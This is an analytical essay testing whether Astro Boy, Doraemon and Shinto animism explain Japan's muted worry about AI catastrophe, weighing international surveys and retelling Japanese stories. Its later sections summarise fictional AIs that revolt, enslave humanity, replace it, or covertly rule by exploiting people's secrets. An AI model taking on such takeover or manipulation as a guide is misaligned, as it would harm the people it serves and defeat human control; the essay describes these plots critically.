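# Do Astro Boy and Doraemon explain Japan's muted concern about AI catastrophe?

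## The claim and who makes it

People who write about artificial intelligence in Japan often attribute the public's attitude toward it to the country's comics and religion. They argue that Japanese children grow up with fictional robots who are friends and helpers, and that Japanese adults keep up customs that treat objects as if they had a spirit. As a result, they say, the public looks forward to advanced AI and worries little about warnings that it could end in catastrophe. This claim can be called the "friendly-robot explanation." Journalists writing in English have repeated versions of it for about twenty years, first about household robots and more recently about machines smarter than people.

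People still make this claim. *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does* (Allen, 2026) notes that the Financial Times ties Japan's affinity for robots to Astro Boy, and that some Japanese commentators trace the public's familiarity with ChatGPT, nicknamed "Chappy" there, to Astro Boy and Doraemon. Allen, who lives in Tokyo, finds the version of the theory that credits religion faintly Orientalist. Chatbots are also popular in the United States, but nobody attributes that to the country's Puritan history.

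Astro Boy is the English name of Tetsuwan Atomu, a robot boy with an atomic heart, whom the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka introduced in 1951. He uses nuclear power for good, and the city of Niiza, north of Tokyo, has registered him as a resident. Doraemon is an earless blue robot cat from the 22nd century whose job is to look after a ten-year-old boy, Nobita. Marshall, who has studied the series in relation to care robots for the elderly, interprets the cat's care as the kind that people in Japan expect of mothers.

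The other half of the claim requires three terms. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, add that the AI would soon afterwards augment itself far beyond the human level. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) distinguishes two very different futures that people call the singularity. In one, machines become superintelligent on their own. In the other, people merge with their technology, become superintelligent themselves, and no longer suffer from disease, ageing or hunger. Doom concern is worry that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. It is much narrower than general unease about AI, so an illustrator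 who fears for her income may have no doom concern.

### From humanoid robots to superintelligence

Early versions of the claim were about humanoid robots. The most careful came from Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. His *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004) drew on Japanese culture and on Western myths and novels about artificial beings to examine whether people in Japan and the West see robots in the same way. He argued that Westerners understand themselves through machines, as when the invention of pumps let people explain the heart as a pump. But each machine that does something only humans could do before also weakens the idea that humans are special, so Westerners are both fascinated and afraid. Western stories from *Frankenstein* onwards accordingly treat making an artificial person as a transgression. In Japan, Kaplan wrote, machines "do not seem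 to affect human specificity" (quoted in Blair, *Why are humans scared of robots?*). He argued that the line between natural and artificial matters less there, and that building a humanoid is a good way to discover natural laws.

Retellings of Kaplan's argument tend to lose some of his caution. He called his article a "preliminary exploration" and argued that Japan lacks a particular taboo. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues point out in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* that he did not assume people in Japan are more fascinated by robots than Westerners are. Blair, a clinical psychologist, turns Kaplan's argument into the flat statement that the Japanese feel no superiority over machines and are therefore unafraid of more capable ones.

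*Japan's humanoid robots* (The Economist, 2005) brought the argument to a wider readership a year later. The magazine reported that commentators in Japan favoured two theories and assumed that each strengthened the other. The first was that Shinto, the native religion, has a strong element of animism, the belief or feeling that things other than people and animals have a soul, life or mind. On this theory, the Japanese liking for robots is unsurprising, and the puzzle is why Christians do not share it. Honda, while developing its humanoid, asked the Vatican whether Westerners would object to a robot in man's image. The second theory was that popular culture had portrayed robots favourably since Astro Boy.

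The Economist's correspondent then doubted that this was the whole story. Japan was short of workers and did not want immigrants. Many people also found robots restful company, because nobody can embarrass a robot. These reasons for wanting robots have little to do with Shinto or Tezuka. The machines in the article are nursing-home helpers, a trumpet player and a robot dog, and its closest reference to catastrophe is a remark about Hollywood films.

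Later versions of the claim are often blunter. The robotics researcher Bruno Siciliano told ScienceDaily (2008) that Japanese comfort with humanoids had "something to do with the Shinto religion". Worldcrunch published an article describing robots, like dragons, as "worshiped in Asia and feared in the West". By 2014, the idea that robots have a special place in Japanese culture was well established in popular discourse and supported by scholarly literature that pointed to animism and favourable media (Sabanovic, 2014). The writer Roland Kelts has since extended the argument to AI, telling DW that the Japanese are "less afraid" of it because in Shinto all things have a spirit.

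Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had already applied it to the fear that machines might come to rule. His 2018 Wired essay, *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, is probably the version that readers in the AI world know best. He wrote that the Japanese have no fear of "our new robot overlords" and are "kind of looking forward to them". Ito gave two reasons. The first was Shinto, in which spirits live in rocks, tools and homes, and humans are not special. He quoted Tezuka, who said that robots met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance" in Japan because people there see humans, insects and rocks as all one. The second was slavery. Western societies enslaved people on an industrial scale and their rulers dreaded revolt, and Ito wondered whether this dread now feeds the fear of robots. He granted that Japan had something like slavery too, but never on that scale.

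Ito offers the slavery argument as a guess. His examples are also odd. The first work he names, *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, is hardly a friendly-robot story. It is an animated series about teenagers who pilot giant bio-mechanical weapons in the aftermath of a global catastrophe. He says it thrilled children with the dream of becoming bionic superheroes, which has little to do with trusting a robot friend.

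The version of the claim closest to AI safety comes from the first Japan AI Alignment Conference, which two companies, Conjecture from London and Araya from Tokyo, held for researchers in 2023. (Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what people want from it.) In *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the organisers listed as one difficulty that Japanese and Western participants started from different assumptions. On the surface, they wrote, Japan is simply more optimistic about technology. Their "more nuanced" explanation was that Buddhist and Shinto ideas lead people to conclude that a superintelligence will be "conscious and aligned by default". A senior researcher from RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, told the meeting that "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible."

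The report is striking, but its evidence is thin. It records the impressions of organisers at a meeting that 27 people from Japan attended in person. The organisers also blamed the difficulty of translating "alignment" into Japanese and their own opening talk, which was too fast and too technical. In a survey after the event, most respondents expressed urgency and concern about alignment. People who spend a weekend at such a conference don't represent Japan as a whole, but if their religious heritage had led them to expect a benign superintelligence, two days of argument seem to have been enough to weaken that expectation. When a reader responded to the write-up by citing Astro Boy, Ito's essay and a story about Shinto ceremonies for new factory robots, the organisers replied that they had had similar intuitions and were glad of examples to support them. The claim often gains support in this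 way from people who have already heard it.

The claim has since appeared in a Bloomberg column that The Japan Times and the Indian broadcaster NDTV also carried. The column was about Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, who had told Nikkei Asia that Asian cultures make it easier to see machines as peers. He said that America imagined the Terminator, while Japan imagined Astro Boy and Doraemon. The columnist found some truth in this and cited a survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 25% of respondents in Japan and 64% in the United States said that products using AI make them nervous. The survey question was about products, and someone who is calm about a shopping assistant may still expect superintelligence to go badly.

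### Hope and indifference

Yamakawa's views fit awkwardly with the friendly-robot explanation. In 2023 hundreds of AI leaders signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and according to the column he recognises the threats that prompted it. He wants humans and AIs to live in symbiosis partly because he thinks it is the most promising way to avert catastrophe.

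People who offer the explanation usually treat hope about the singularity and indifference to warnings as one attitude. But a person can also be indifferent to the warnings without being hopeful, because they expect little from AI of any kind. This may be common in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes the country's answers in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which drew on Ipsos surveys, as "strikingly pessimistic". If few people are nervous about AI products and few expect much good from AI, affection for robots is a strange explanation for their lack of concern.

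These hopes also differ. Ito's young *Evangelion* fans hoped to become cyborgs, which fits the idea of a singularity in which people merge with technology, while a child who wants a Doraemon hopes for a companion. Someone could have either hope without having a view on whether an independent superintelligence would be safe. The RIKEN researcher did have such a view, and started from the premise, shared by many of the most pessimistic Western writers, that nobody could control a superintelligence.

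Indifference, too, can mean that people have heard the warnings and dismissed them, or that the warnings have barely reached them. The conference organisers wrote that alignment ideas had received very little attention in Japan. Stories about friendly robots might explain why people dismiss the warnings, but not why they haven't heard them.

### The five links

Comics and animism can keep a country calm about superintelligence only if five things are true. Two of these, about the stories and the animism, are partly substitutes, since either might warm people to machines without the other. If any of the other three is false, the explanation fails, at least in its usual form.

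1. Doom concern in Japan is muted. Surveys that put the question about human extinction or loss of control to people in several countries, and found Japan in the middle or near the top, would break this link and leave nothing to explain. Low product nervousness cannot establish it.

2. The stories are friendly. A single evil robot would not refute this. *No Place for Robots* grants that Japanese science fiction has them and still finds the dominant view of robots in Japan since the 1920s very positive. The link would break if works just as popular and well loved showed machines as a danger, or if Astro Boy and Doraemon turned out to be less reassuring on the page than in memory. It would also weaken if Western fiction were as friendly, and Ito concedes that the West has R2-D2 and the Jetsons' robot maid.

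3. Animism is distinctive of Japan, and it makes people friendly to machines. Evidence that people elsewhere treat objects as alive just as readily would break the first part. There are hints of it in the sources that make the claim: The Economist's correspondent kept calling a Sony robot "him", and Ito retells the story of an American officer who stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot because it seemed inhumane. The second part would break if people in Japan who feel that objects have souls were no fonder of robots than their neighbours. A thing with a spirit can, after all, be frightening.

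4. People in Japan like robots more than people elsewhere do. Studies that asked the same questions in several countries and found Japan no warmer would break this link, and some have. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, surveyed 467 people from seven countries and found the Japanese less positive than the stereotype, with Americans the most positive. In the survey by Syrdal and colleagues, Japanese respondents volunteered more negative feelings about humanoids than British ones. Both studies used convenience samples, the former drawing on universities and online forums for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog, so they count against the link without settling the matter for whole populations.

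5. Liking robots lowers doom concern. This is the step from Doraemon to superintelligence, and those who make the claim rarely argue for it. To test it, researchers would have to measure both attitudes in the same people. If those who like robots worried about losing control of AI as much as everyone else, the link would break, however fond of robots the country as a whole might be. A comparison of national averages cannot do this job, because Japan and the United States differ in far too many other ways. The friendly-robot explanation is a claim of mediation, a causal path in which one factor affects another by changing something in between: stories and animism change how people feel about robots, and those feelings change what they think about superintelligence. The conference organisers' version takes a shortcut. If Buddhist and Shinto ideas lead people to believe that any superintelligence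 will be conscious and well disposed, liking robots need not come into it, and that version could survive a failure of links 4 and 5. It would then need evidence of its own, that people in Japan who hold such religious ideas really do expect a kinder superintelligence than those who do not.

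## How worried about AI people in Japan are

Writers who call Japan relaxed about AI usually cite an annual Ipsos survey that asks people in about thirty countries whether they agree that products and services using AI "make me nervous". In Japan, 23% agreed in 2023 and 25% in 2024. Ipsos (2025) recorded 29% the following year, when the average across 30 countries was 53% and no other country was below 40%. In the latest edition, Ipsos (2026), 31% of respondents in Japan agreed and 55% disagreed.

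The number is low but rising slowly. A two-point rise could be chance, since Ipsos interviewed fewer than 800 people per country on average in 2025, but an eight-point rise in three years probably isn't. Meanwhile, the share of respondents in Japan who said AI products excite them went from 51% in 2023 to 46% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

A bad translation is unlikely to explain the low score. Ipsos (2024) translated "nervous" in its Japanese summary as *fuan o kanjiru* ("to feel uneasy"), an everyday phrase that is, if anything, a little broader than the English word. If the questionnaire used the same phrase, respondents should have found it easy to agree with.

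Japan's other answers in 2026 were lukewarm. Half of the respondents thought that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 30% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Only 48% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share in 32 countries. In 2025, 41% had said so, and 38% said they knew which products and services use AI. Most respondents in Japan were therefore telling Ipsos how they felt about products that, by their own account, they could not confidently identify.

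Ipsos described Japan in 2025 as an outlier, "neither excited nor nervous". "Neither excited" is a little unfair, because Japan ranked 16th of 30 countries for excitement, ahead of all five that Ipsos groups as the Anglosphere (the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland and Australia). Japan is unusual in its lack of nervousness. Excitement alone cannot explain this, because people can be excited and nervous at once. In 2026, India and Thailand were far more excited about AI products than Japan, at 79% and 77%, and about twice as nervous.

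Trust doesn't explain Japan's low nervousness either. Ipsos suggested that Americans are nervous partly because few of them, 31% in 2025, trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Japan the figure was 32%, yet people there were less than half as nervous. People in Japan also didn't especially trust AI. Ipsos asked whether people trust AI not to discriminate against any group, and whether they trust other people not to. In Japan 39% trusted AI and 30% trusted people. The averages across all 30 countries were 54% and 45%, so AI's nine-point lead in Japan was no bigger than average. These questions cover only bias, but if a special warmth towards machines explained the low nervousness, it might have shown up in the answers.

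Trust in particular companies may be growing faster. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) calls Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff", based on a tracking poll of whether people trust AI brands to do the right thing. This poll, too, measures attitudes to products and the firms that sell them.

### Questions about catastrophe

Someone can be comfortable with AI products and still dread superintelligence, or be nervous about AI because of faked videos or automated hiring without ever having thought about human extinction. When Ipsos asked in 2025 which uses of AI made people uncomfortable, the most common answers worldwide were political advertising, news writing, screening of job applicants and disinformation.

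The most useful evidence on catastrophe comes from an online survey that the polling company Deltapoll ran in October 2023, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit. It interviewed 1,137 adults in Japan and similar numbers in eight other countries. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* summarises the results. One question asked about a statement AI leaders had signed a few months earlier, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

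Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. The British summary gives no separate figure for Japan, but these ranges imply that at least 40% of people there agreed, at least three times as many as disagreed. At least three in ten took neither side. Many people therefore had no view, but the figures don't suggest that the public had heard the warning and dismissed it.

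Deltapoll also asked whether the potential risks of AI outweigh the potential benefits. In Japan, as in Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the largest group thought they do, while in Italy, Singapore and South Korea the largest group thought the opposite. More than half of respondents in "nearly all" of the nine countries were worried about each of three risks (the loss of human control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons), though Japan could be an exception.

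There is some reason to suspect that concern about AI is muted in Japan, because support there was the lowest of the nine countries on both questions about what to do. In Japan, 59% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe, compared with 76% in both Britain and Singapore. And 51% in Japan supported a government-backed safety institute, compared with 65% in Italy. Both measures still had majority support in Japan.

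The extinction question probably overstates concern, because it is easy to agree that something ought to be a global priority, and the question suggests a risk that respondents may never have thought of themselves. Far fewer people pick AI when pollsters make them choose between risks. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, respondents picked the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% in each country included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. YouGov did not cover Japan, but there is no reason to think that the form of the question matters less there. The 40% or more who agreed with Deltapoll's sentence probably include many who would never have named AI unprompted.

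The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports an Ipsos survey of 24,471 adults in 34 countries. An average of 27% thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year, and fear was highest in India, Indonesia and China. The question is closer to loss of control than asking whether AI products make people nervous, but it stops short of human extinction, covers only twelve months, and leaves "problems" undefined.

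Poll answers also depend on what the technology is called. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, about half of respondents in 16 countries had confidence in AI built for narrow tasks, but confidence dropped when Ipsos used the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence" instead. Japan's reputation for calm rests largely on questions about AI "products and services", which is one of the more reassuring ways to describe the technology.

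A newer poll suggests that worry about control is now common in many countries. In June 2026 the British research firm Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Views on whether AI would make society better or worse were, on balance, most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany, so Japan was less negative than any of those five. This is limited evidence about Japanese fears of losing control of AI, because the question was about society in general, and people who think AI will do more good than harm can still have those fears.

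South Korea is the clearest example of how far nervousness about AI products can diverge from concern about extinction. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, it tied with Poland for the second-lowest nervousness about AI products, at 40%, and 69% of respondents were excited about them. In Deltapoll's survey, the largest group of South Koreans expected more benefits than risks. Yet South Korea also had the highest share of people agreeing that extinction from AI should be a global priority. Germans were more pessimistic about risks and benefits but were the least likely to agree about extinction. Japan's 23% in 2023 therefore doesn't show that the Japanese were unworried about extinction, since the same reasoning would have placed South Korea near the bottom of Deltapoll's ranking that autumn.

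### Why the surveys seem to conflict

The polls appear to conflict partly because they asked about different things. In 2023, 52% of Ipsos's respondents in Japan agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. That October, the largest group in Deltapoll's Japanese sample thought that AI has more risks than benefits. These views are compatible, since a product such as a translation app is useful and has few drawbacks, while "the potential risks of AI" include whatever the respondent has read about weapons, unemployment or runaway machines.

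Survey results depend on the answers offered, too. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025. Respondents could say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In Japan, 28% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 55% were equally both. Only South Koreans chose "equally both" more often, at 61%, and the median for that answer across all the countries was 42%.

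Because so many people in Japan were equally concerned and excited, the country's rank depends on whether one counts them as worried. Japan came 20th of 25 by the share who were mainly concerned, far behind the United States, where it was 50%. If one also counts those who were equally concerned and excited, Japan came ninth with 83%, a little behind France and Britain and only five points behind the United States.

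Ipsos offers no such middle answer to its nervousness statement. People can agree, disagree or decline to do either. In the United States, 64% told Ipsos in 2025 that AI products made them nervous, while 50% told Pew that they were mainly concerned, so many Americans with mixed feelings presumably called themselves nervous. In Japan the two figures were almost equal, at 29% and 28%, so it looks as if people there who were equally concerned and excited mostly denied being nervous. This is a guess, because the two surveys covered different people, but it would explain how Japan could be the least nervous of 30 countries in the Ipsos survey and above the median for at least some concern in the Pew survey.

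This may reflect how people answer surveys. Survey researchers have long suspected that people in Japan avoid strong statements and prefer the middle of a scale, and the 2025 Ipsos results fit that suspicion. The table shows the share who agreed with each of the ten agree-or-disagree statements and the share who neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Statement in the 2025 Ipsos survey | Agreed, Japan | Agreed, 30-country average | Neither, Japan | Neither, average |
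|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 41% | 67% | 11% | 8% |
| I know which products and services use AI | 38% | 52% | 13% | 13% |
| AI products make me nervous | 29% | 53% | 17% | 8% |
| AI products make me excited | 46% | 52% | 14% | 9% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48% | 56% | 20% | 14% |
| I trust companies that use AI with my data | 31% | 48% | 20% | 10% |
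| I trust AI not to discriminate | 39% | 54% | 18% | 11% |
| I trust people not to discriminate | 30% | 45% | 14% | 8% |
| AI products should have to disclose that they use AI | 66% | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| I trust my government to regulate AI responsibly | 32% | 54% | 17% | 9% |

People in Japan agreed less than the average with all ten statements, by 16 points overall. They were less likely to say that AI makes them nervous, and also less likely to say that it makes them excited. Of the 30 countries, Japan had the lowest share who agreed that companies should disclose their use of AI, an uncontroversial demand. When Ipsos asked whether people would trust a brand more, less or the same if it used AI to enhance its product images, 59% in Japan chose the middle option. The average was 38%, and no other country was above 47%.

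Undecided people account for almost none of Japan's low nervousness. Without them, 35% of people in Japan were nervous, against 58% on average, and the gap is barely smaller than when they are included.

A general reluctance to agree with survey statements is harder to correct for. One rough method is to subtract the share of people who are excited from the share who are nervous in each country, since reluctance should lower both. The result is close to zero for the average country, plus 26 for the United States and minus 17 for Japan. Five countries (Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and Peru) score even lower. Japan is therefore the least nervous country by a wide margin, but only one of several where excitement comfortably outweighs nervousness. The method is crude because it assumes that reluctance affects positive and negative statements equally, and Ipsos did not design its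 survey for this use. Even so, the result suggests that Japan's calm about AI products is real and that the famous figure exaggerates it.

The same habit is a reason for caution about Deltapoll's results. Japan's last place on testing and on a safety institute may reflect weaker concern, or it may reflect a general tendency to agree less with pollsters' statements. Japan trailed the leading countries by 17 points on testing and 14 on the institute, about as far as it fell below the average Ipsos country on a typical statement. A reluctance of that size would also lower the share of Japanese respondents who agreed about extinction, so that figure, too, probably understates Japan's concern relative to other countries.

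Differences in sampling seem to matter less than differences in the questions and answer options. Ipsos surveyed people under 75 online, while Pew phoned adults of any age in Japan. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI, and that older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. An online sample that excludes the oldest people should therefore appear somewhat less worried than the country as a whole, and more so in Japan than in most places, because Japan has so many old people. But Deltapoll also surveyed people online, and its respondents in Japan leaned towards seeing AI as a risk.

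In Pew's survey, 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country, rising to 77% among those under 35. A few weeks later, Ipsos found that people in Japan were the least likely of any country surveyed to say they understood AI. Both findings can be true, since people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and some may be too modest to say they do. But they rule out the simple explanation that people in Japan are calm because they haven't heard about AI.

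### Public worry and public debate

Polls can show what people think when asked, but not whether anyone is raising the subject in public. A loud national debate about AI catastrophe takes a few hundred active people: researchers who publish on it, journalists who cover it, campaigners who organise around it and legislators who call hearings. The opinions of the other hundred million only loosely limit how much debate there is.

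The conference organisers who wrote in 2023 that alignment had received very little attention in Japan were describing researchers and institutions. Deltapoll interviewed the public that year and found at least two in five people willing to call preventing extinction from AI a global priority. These findings are compatible, because many people in Japan will accept the warning when a pollster reads it to them, even though few people with a platform were repeating it. In the countries YouGov surveyed, the press sometimes dwells on the apocalypse, but most respondents still did not rank AI among the most likely ways for humanity to end.

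Proponents of the friendly-robot explanation assume that the Japanese public is unworried about superintelligence, but none of these surveys has found that. The evidence that people in Japan worry less about AI catastrophe than people elsewhere is Japan's last place on two policy questions in 2023, and a national habit of withholding agreement could produce that result by itself. Even if Japan's share on the extinction question was 40%, the lowest it can have been, Japan would be level with Germany, which had no Astro Boy and where people worry a good deal about AI products.

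Two facts need explaining. The first is that people in Japan are calmer about AI products than people in most rich countries. The gap seems too large to come only from how they tend to answer surveys, although it has been narrowing since 2023. Affection for robots might explain it, and so might low expectations of what AI will do. The second fact is that Japanese experts and institutions said so little about catastrophe while a good part of the public was ready to take it seriously. Childhood reading could explain this only if it influenced AI researchers and officials more than everyone else.

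## What Japanese stories say about robots and AI

As children, Japan's AI researchers and officials probably read about a robot uprising. *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, the two works that the friendly-robot explanation relies on, each contain at least one. Their heroes are kind, but the stories are often about cruelty, revolt and war. In some other Japanese fiction, machines rule humanity or wipe it out.

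### Astro Boy

In *Astro Boy*, Dr Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident in 2003 and builds Astro, a robot that looks exactly like the boy, to replace him. Tenma loves the robot until he notices that it does not grow, and then he sells it to a circus. According to the website of Tezuka Productions, which manages Tezuka's work, Tenma's successor, Dr Ochanomizu, then wins legal rights for robots, and Astro leaves the circus for a home in the suburbs, robot parents and a place at primary school. Astro first appeared as a side character in another comic, *Ambassador Atom*, and his own series ran in a monthly boys' magazine from April 1952 to March 1968.

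Retellings tend to soften this beginning. In Reactor's *What Manga, Anime, and Japanese History Teaches Us About Loving Robots* (2019), Tenma rejects the robot for a while, then comes to value him and bonds with him. That fits the 2009 film better than the original comic, in which another man rescues the robot.

Most of the *Astro Boy* stories are about friction between humans and robots. Classmates bully Astro, and he has to put up with it because robots cannot harm people. *The Robot as Subaltern*, a 2010 essay on the blog New Savanna, describes several typical plots. In "Robot Land", a theme park hides an underground factory where enslaved robots make weapons. In "The Death Balloon", a criminal working for an anti-robot candidate for mayor releases exploding balloons that look like Astro. In "A Robot President", Astro guards a newly elected head of state whose enemies want to destroy him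 for being a robot.

The danger in these plots comes from people, even when a machine does the damage. Penguin Random House (2002) describes two such stories from one volume. In the first, a sultan builds a giant robot to rule all other robots, and in the second, a professor invents a device that sends machines berserk.

In *Astro Boy*, suspicion of robots is usually a mistake. Inspector Tawashi suspects a robot whenever there is a crime, and has suspected Astro several times. Whenever something goes wrong, people say they should have known better than to trust a robot, and Tezuka Productions interprets this as the same prejudice that people show towards foreigners. This is probably the comic's best support for the friendly-robot explanation. A child who learned from it that fear of robots is a kind of bigotry might be slow to take warnings about AI seriously as an adult.

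The robots also live under strict laws. Red Circle Authors' *March of the Japanese Robot Writers* counts ten, compared with the three that the American writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. A robot must serve mankind and call its maker "father". It may not go abroad or change its appearance without permission, and it may not damage human homes or tools. Tezuka made these laws look more like the rules of a slave society than the safety measures an engineer might see in them.

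In the Astro Boy story "The Blue Knight" (1965), robots rebel against humans. The Knight, an armoured figure on horseback, attacks places around the world where people mistreat robots, and kills the overseers and any robots that defend them. As Slings & Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19* recounts, humans respond by herding thousands of robots into concentration camps to destroy them. Astro at first refuses to join the Knight, but changes his mind when his family ends up in the camps.

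Astro later wrecks himself protecting Dr Rosso, the Knight's inventor, from the Knight. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010) treats this as the end of the series, in March 1966, but the serial continued for two more years. In the next story, Tenma rebuilds Astro, with disastrous results. The more famous ending, in which Astro flies into the sun to save the Earth, comes from the television series.

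New Savanna's *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022) grants that some robots in *Astro Boy* "go nuts", but argues that none comes close to threatening all of humanity. The Blue Knight comes closest, but he rebels because humans are cruel, so the remedy is to treat robots justly. The usual warning about superintelligence is instead that a very capable machine with the wrong goal could be lethal even if nobody had wronged it. A reader who accepted Tezuka's politics might conclude that robots are dangerous only to people who mistreat them.

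### What Tezuka said about it

Tezuka wrote in a 1967 newspaper article that he had never meant to create a story "about a glorious scientific civilization" (quoted by New Savanna from a book by his translator, Frederik Schodt). His subject was the misunderstandings that might arise between humans and robots. He was inspired by a beating American soldiers gave him after the war, when he could not make himself understood in English.

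In *Save Our Mother Earth*, published in 1989, the year he died, Tezuka wrote that it bothered him a great deal that people thought *Astro Boy* promised a future in which technology would bring prosperity and happiness. He had also meant to show how technology that advances rapidly without regard for nature or humanity divides society, creates discrimination and hurts living things. *共同参画社会の先駆者* (Tanioka, 2023) quotes another passage from the book, saying that scientific progress should have made people happy but had become a villain that torments the Earth.

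Tezuka also worried that machines would displace people. In a magazine essay quoted in Tezuka Productions' *MESSAGE FOR EARTH*, he wrote that computers might free humans from physical and intellectual work, or might banish humans from it and turn them into "mere slaves of computers". In that case, he wrote, robots might become the real people of the future. Much earlier, in *The Future World* (1951), he had imagined radiation from nuclear tests producing a species more intelligent than humans. At the end, a biologist warns that superior creatures may one day conquer humanity.

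But readers don't necessarily remember what an author intended. Tezuka's editor had asked for a robot readers could feel close to, one who "cries, laughs and gets angry for justice". In 1965, under pressure to suit the times, Tezuka reluctantly made Astro darker and angrier, and found that readers disliked the change as much as he did. He also noticed that his young readers imagined robots like Astro already flying around and helping people in daily life.

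Television probably simplified the stories further. In the Los Angeles Times' *Astro Boy as role model*, Schodt calls the original comics "much more sophisticated than the animated series". The cartoonist Naoki Urasawa, who retold one of them as the murder mystery *Pluto*, calls Tezuka's stories "very, very dark" in an interview that Popverse quotes. He says people often mistake them for light-hearted.

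If that misconception is common, it matters more to the friendly-robot explanation than the plots do. Sakurai (2017), in *Robots and pensioners to the rescue*, describes Astro's world as one where robots are "mostly friendly" instead of scary. Tanioka, a university president who quotes Tezuka's warnings, still believes that people in Japan have fewer negative feelings about the word "robot" than people anywhere else. Tanioka partly credits Tezuka with teaching them that robots are friends.

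### Doraemon

Nobita's great-great-grandson sends Doraemon back from the future to improve the family's prospects. The robot cat keeps a supply of gadgets in his pocket, and in a typical episode Nobita borrows one, gets greedy and regrets it. One gadget, a liquid called Baibain, makes a sweet bun double every five minutes. Nobita can't eat the buns fast enough, so Doraemon has to send them into space on a rocket. With another gadget, Nobita makes everyone who annoys him disappear, until he is alone in the world. Doraemon is trustworthy, but his gadgets are often dangerous when a ten-year-old uses them.

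In the film *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (March 1986), robots are the enemy. Nobita and Doraemon assemble a giant robot from parts Nobita finds, then discover that it is a weapon. It belongs to the army of a robot planet, which plans to invade Earth and enslave humans. Riruru, a robot spy who looks like a girl, has come to prepare for the invasion. She changes sides after she is injured and Nobita's friend Shizuka nurses her.

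The film also explains how the robots became dangerous. Long ago, a scientist who despaired of humans built the first two robots and hoped that their descendants would create a paradise. He gave them a competitive instinct so that they would improve themselves. Their descendants became masters and slaves instead, and when the robots abolished slavery among themselves, they decided to enslave humans. The children cannot defeat the army, so Shizuka and Riruru travel back in time to ask the scientist to give the first robots some concern for others. He collapses before he can finish, and Riruru completes the work, although she will vanish along with the army as a result.

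This story is much closer to warnings about AI than the Blue Knight's is. Nobody has mistreated these robots. Their maker meant well, but the goal he chose had terrible consequences once they became powerful, and by then nobody could correct it except by going back to the beginning. Very few films for primary-school children have a plot that depends on a mistake in specifying a machine's values.

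Disaster comes about differently in *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* (1993). The people of a distant planet let robots do all their work, and eventually find even inventing too much trouble, so they build a robot to do it for them. Its inventions make them still more comfortable, until they are too weak to resist when it leads the other robots in a revolt. Some AI researchers now worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over one task after another to AI and lose control without any single moment of defeat. The film has the same idea, followed by a more traditional uprising.

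### Revolt, rule and war

Stories of robot uprisings reached Japan together with the word "robot". In 1924 a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word, which ends with artificial workers killing every human but one. The play set off a wave of Japanese stories about artificial people. According to Red Circle Authors, the writers of these stories saw robots both as tools and as potential threats to human life. Tezuka read the play as a boy in 1938. In his *Metropolis*, published two years before Astro first appeared, an artificial being leads a robot revolt.

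In the television cartoon *Casshan* (1973–74), a scientist builds an android to deal with pollution. Lightning brings it to life, and it declares that it will rule humanity and builds a robot army. The scientist's son gives up his human body to become an android strong enough to fight it. Apart from the loss of control, the plot has little in common with modern warnings about AI, since an accident starts the disaster and the machines rely on force.

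In *Vivy* (2021), another television series, AIs everywhere suddenly start killing people in 2161. A scientist sends a program back a hundred years to recruit Vivy, a robot singer, who must change the history of AI one event at a time. She changes many details but does not prevent the massacre. Its cause is the Archive, a system that oversees the world's AIs. It has watched people become dependent on AI and stop developing, and has concluded that AIs should take humanity's place. Vivy finally sings a song that stops the machines, including herself.

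In other stories, machines govern without a war. Shinichi Hoshi wrote *Koe no Ami* ("The Net of Voices", 1970) when few people had ever used a computer. In it, the residents of an apartment building use the telephone for everything from shopping advice to medical diagnosis, and to confide their troubles. The computers at the other end store what callers say. Once connected to one another, the computers begin to act on their own, using anonymous calls and people's secrets to influence behaviour. Life becomes calm and orderly, and hardly anyone realises that the computers are in charge.

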